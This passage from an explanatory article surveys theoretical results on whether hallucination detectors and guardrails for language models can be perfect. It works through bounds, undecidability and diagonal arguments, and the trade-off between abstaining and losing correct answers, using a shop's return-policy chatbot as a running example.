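The detector has a list of candidates for K, but the list doesn't show which one is right. It receives the members of K one at a time, in any order and possibly with repeats. It can also check whether a particular statement belongs to G or to any of the candidates. After each example, it guesses whether the model hallucinates. It succeeds if all its guesses are correct from some point on.

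In their example, the statements are whole numbers and the candidates are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on. Suppose K is the set of even numbers. A model that produces the multiples of 4 doesn't hallucinate, although it leaves out even numbers such as 2 and 6. A model that produces the multiples of 3 hallucinates, because some of them, such as 3 and 9, are odd.

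Karbasi and colleagues prove that a successful detector exists exactly when a learner could identify K from the same examples. Earlier work had shown that such identification is impossible for most collections of candidates. It is possible for the multiples, although Karbasi and colleagues say otherwise. The detector can compute the greatest common divisor of the numbers it has received. Once 2 appears, the result stays 2, so the detector has identified K. It can then check the model's output against the even numbers and will eventually find the 3.

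The theorem still holds, and a different collection of candidates shows why detection can be impossible. Suppose K could be the set of whole numbers from 1 to n, for any n, or the set of all whole numbers. A model that can produce every whole number hallucinates if K stops at some n, but not if K contains all whole numbers.

An opponent can defeat any detector. The opponent shows the number 1 repeatedly until the detector flags the model as hallucinating. A successful detector must do this eventually, since K might contain only 1. The opponent then shows 2 repeatedly until the detector flags the model again, then 3, and so on. If this continues forever, the examples include every whole number, so the model never hallucinated, but the detector flagged it infinitely many times.

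Labelled false statements make it possible to detect whether a model hallucinates. If the detector eventually receives every possible statement, each marked true or false, it only needs to check whether the model can produce any of those marked false. If the model hallucinates, the detector will eventually receive a false statement that the model can produce.

Neither result directly covers the shop's guardrail. Karbasi and colleagues ask whether a model ever produces a falsehood, while the shop needs to know whether one answer is false. Their formal setup has no prompts and doesn't limit the detector's computing time or the number of examples. Even a successful detector gives no sign of when its guesses have become reliable. The positive result requires somebody to label every false statement correctly, so that person must already know the ground truth. Karbasi and colleagues leave open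 how many false examples a practical detector would need and whether it could work with wrong labels.

They see their result as support for training with expert feedback. Good labels did matter for the probes that Rathmayr and colleagues trained, but labels can go out of date.

### Why base models make errors

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* summarizes research that later appeared in *Nature*. In the published version, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove a lower bound on the errors of a base model, even if its training text contains no errors:

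err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V| / |E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model produces an error, V is the set of valid texts, E is the set of plausible but wrong ones, and |V| and |E| are their sizes. The bound relates err to err_iiv, the error rate on a task called Is-It-Valid, which is to classify texts as valid or not. Half of the texts are valid ones drawn from the training distribution, and half are errors chosen at random from E. The classifier accepts a text if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|.

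The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration. It is the difference between the probability that the model produces a text the classifier accepts and the probability that the training source does. Suppose err_iiv is 12%, δ is 1%, and each person has two valid responses (the right birthday and "I don't know") and 364 wrong dates. The bound is then 0.24 − 0.005 − 0.01, so the model must err at least 22% of the time.

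The classifier can make two kinds of mistake. If it accepts a wrong text, the model has given that text a probability above 1/|E|. The text makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test mix, so it adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. If the classifier rejects valid texts, the total probability the model puts on rejected texts must be within δ of the training source's. Valid texts can account for at most |V|/|E| of that total, because each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest must be on errors.

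Birthdays are a hard case because no pattern connects a person's name to a date. Kalai and colleagues show that a calibrated base model's error rate on such facts is at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The result relies on Alan Turing's method of estimating the chance that the next sample will be new from the share of samples seen only once. Models rarely get a country's capital wrong, because training text repeats it many times.

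The full bound subtracts some small terms. With N training examples and a share sr of facts seen once, it holds with at least 99% probability:

err ≥ sr − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ

If sr is 20% and δ is zero, a billion examples give a bound of about 19%, but a million give only about 8%.

Further training or a guardrail can make δ large, which weakens the bound. A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors. If the training source gives that reply 10% of the time, δ is 0.9, and the bound doesn't require any errors. OpenAI's preprint states that hallucinations are inevitable "only for base models". But further training can also increase δ without removing errors, as in the overconfident tuned models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested.

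In the birthday example, a guardrail with no record of the person's birthday can't distinguish the right date from the 364 wrong ones, but it may be able to detect that the model has no basis for an answer. If the model picks dates at random, blocking them all prevents 364 wrong answers for every right one lost, on average, which is worthwhile.

Blocking removes many more correct answers when the model is often right. Suppose the model gets 70% of a group of questions right, and the guardrail can't distinguish the right answers from the wrong ones. To stop the 30% that are wrong, it must also block the 70% that are right.

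### Truths that no program can compute

A guardrail may also fail because no program can do the required computation, even with all the relevant information. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) define a policy as a set of forbidden outputs. A perfect guardrail blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. They prove that if a model can produce any finite text, a perfect guardrail exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some program can determine, for any text and in finite time, whether the policy forbids it.

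A program that decides the policy can act as the guardrail, and a perfect guardrail would give a way to decide the policy. If the policy is undecidable, every guardrail makes infinitely many errors, because one that made only finitely many could be made perfect with a list of corrections.

One example is a policy that forbids false statements of arithmetic. No program can decide the truth of every statement about whole numbers, so any guardrail that blocks all the false ones also blocks infinitely many true ones. A guardrail could, for instance, pass only statements that come with a proof accepted by the proof checker Lean. If Lean and the translations of statements into its language were faultless, this guardrail would block every false statement, but it would also block true statements that nobody had proved.

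Amer and colleagues stress that their theorem doesn't imply any minimum average error rate. It also doesn't rule out a perfect guardrail for outputs of limited length. There are finitely many such outputs, so in principle a table could list the correct verdict for each one. But someone would have to know the verdicts, and the table would be too large to build.

The theorem has little to do with the returns page. It treats a policy as a fixed set of texts, whereas "You have 30 days" can be true one week and false the next. Checking that statement takes almost no computation, but it requires a fact that the guardrail doesn't have.

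### Questions designed to defeat every model

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, use an argument called diagonalization. They list all the models in some class, list all possible questions, and then define the right answers so that every model gets at least one wrong. With three models and two possible answers, it might look like this:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
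|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **A** | B | A |
| Model 2 | A | **A** | B |
| Model 3 | B | B | **B** |
| Right answer, by definition | B | B | A |

The right answer to each question is the opposite of the bold answer above it. With more possible answers, Xu and colleagues can make the right answer to question 10 differ from the answers of the first ten models, the right answer to question 11 differ from those of the first eleven, and so on. Each model then fails on infinitely many questions. A model combined with an automatic guardrail is also a program, so adding the guardrail doesn't by itself avoid this result.

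The proof makes strong assumptions. Its formal definition gives every question exactly one right output, which leaves no room for "I don't know", although Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They also choose the right answers to contradict the models, and the proof does not show that questions about law or shopping have right answers that contradict the models in this way.

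They also say their general theorem doesn't apply when a model receives external knowledge, and they list programmed guardrails among the potentially useful remedies. So despite its title, the paper doesn't show that a system with lookups and the option to abstain must hallucinate.

### Infinitely many errors can still be rare

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats the diagonal argument and calls hallucination "pervasive rather than exceptional". But a model can fail on infinitely many questions and still almost never fail in use. Suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that fails on every question from the 21st onwards would give a wrong answer to only about one in a million of the questions users ask.

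Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) prove in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* that, for some set of right answers, every model fails on infinitely many inputs. They also prove that, with enough good training data, a suitable training method can make the probability of a hallucination arbitrarily small. They conclude that when hallucinations cause practical problems, the cause is the data or the algorithm, not the diagonal argument behind the first result.

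This is a good reply to the diagonal argument, but it doesn't show how to build such a model. The proof uses a program that memorizes the answers to all short questions and returns an empty reply to the rest. The number of examples it needs grows exponentially with question length. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10²⁸ possible strings of 20 characters. Suzuki and colleagues explain that they assumed nothing about the structure of language, and that realistic assumptions could reduce the amount of data needed.

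They also assume that the training answers are correct, that users ask the same mix of questions as in the training data, and that the right answers don't change over time. The shop breaks the last assumption when it cuts the return period, and no amount of data from before the change can reveal the new period.

### Conflicts inside the model

Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, describes a different kind of limit. In the paper's main model, the parts of an LLM compete to influence its answer, like bidders in an auction. Karpowicz proves that when these parts compete over a fact they all hold, no way of combining them can do four things at once: report their knowledge truthfully, add no confidence beyond what they supplied, keep every relevant part contributing, and give the best answer their knowledge supports.

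The result depends on that conflict and on how the model accounts for each part's contribution. It also doesn't show that the answer is false. Karpowicz notes that a model can be more confident than its parts justify and still be right.

In one of the paper's examples, a model knows that two countries were negotiating a trade agreement but doesn't know the outcome, and it can say exactly that. Karpowicz objects that users may find this answer unsatisfying. That matters to a company, but it doesn't stop a guardrail from preventing falsehoods.

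Karpowicz's second main result is more relevant to grounding checks. Under certain conditions, a program can certify that a body of evidence supports an answer, though not that the answer is true.

### Saying "I don't know"

A system that answers very few questions is the simplest counterexample to the claim that hallucination is inevitable. OpenAI describes one that combines a calculator with a database of fixed questions, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. If the database is correct, the system never hallucinates, but it is useless to almost anyone who wants an LLM.

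More useful systems have to choose how much to refuse. Kalai and colleagues tested a simple check on SimpleQA with four leading models from late 2025. Each model answered every question twice and then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they were, the system gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained:

| Model | Right, before | Right, after | Wrong, before | Wrong, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
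| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

For GPT-5, the check prevented about 30 wrong answers per 100 questions and lost seven right ones. Many users would accept that trade, but every model still gave wrong answers that passed the check, and removing those too would have meant refusing more questions. The shares of wrong answers were calculated from the reported accuracy and a second score, the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones.

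### What it costs to remove every error

A guarded system can always refuse to answer, so no theorem here shows that it must hallucinate. However, if the assistant correctly answers any question whose answer the guardrail can neither compute nor look up, a guardrail that is certain never to pass a falsehood must also block some correct answers.

The cost depends on how well the guardrail's input separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose an assistant gives 10,000 answers, and the guardrail can sort them into four groups but can't distinguish between answers within a group:

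| What the guardrail can tell | Answers | Right | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calculator confirms the customer's sum | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0 |
| A stored page supports the answer | 7,000 | 6,930 | 70 |
| No page, but repeated answers agree | 800 | 600 | 200 |
| No page, and repeated answers differ | 200 | 40 | 160 |

To let no false answers through, the guardrail has to block every group that contains one. It then passes only the 2,000 sums, and users lose 7,570 of the 9,570 right answers. If the company accepts the 70 false answers in the second group, the guardrail can pass 9,000 answers, of which 0.8% are false, and users lose only 640 right ones.

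*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) uses simulated data to show that eliminating hallucinations means suppressing a lot of correct information, unless a system can separate right and wrong answers very well. It calls this loss a "utility tax".

New information can reduce the number of right answers a guardrail must block to remove every false one. If the shop gave the guardrail a register of policies that was always current, it could separate the 70 false answers in the second group from the 6,930 right ones. It could then pass 8,930 answers, none of them false, and block only 640 right ones. A better score computed from the same stored pages couldn't do this, because by assumption the true and false answers in that group look the same.

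For rules that depend on what an output means, Amer and colleagues recommend setting a tolerable error rate instead of requiring that a system never break them. The company should also state what kind of use the rate covers, including any deliberate attempts to get around the guardrail. The shop must then decide how many customers it is willing to misinform about the return period, and how many correct answers it will withhold to avoid misinforming more.
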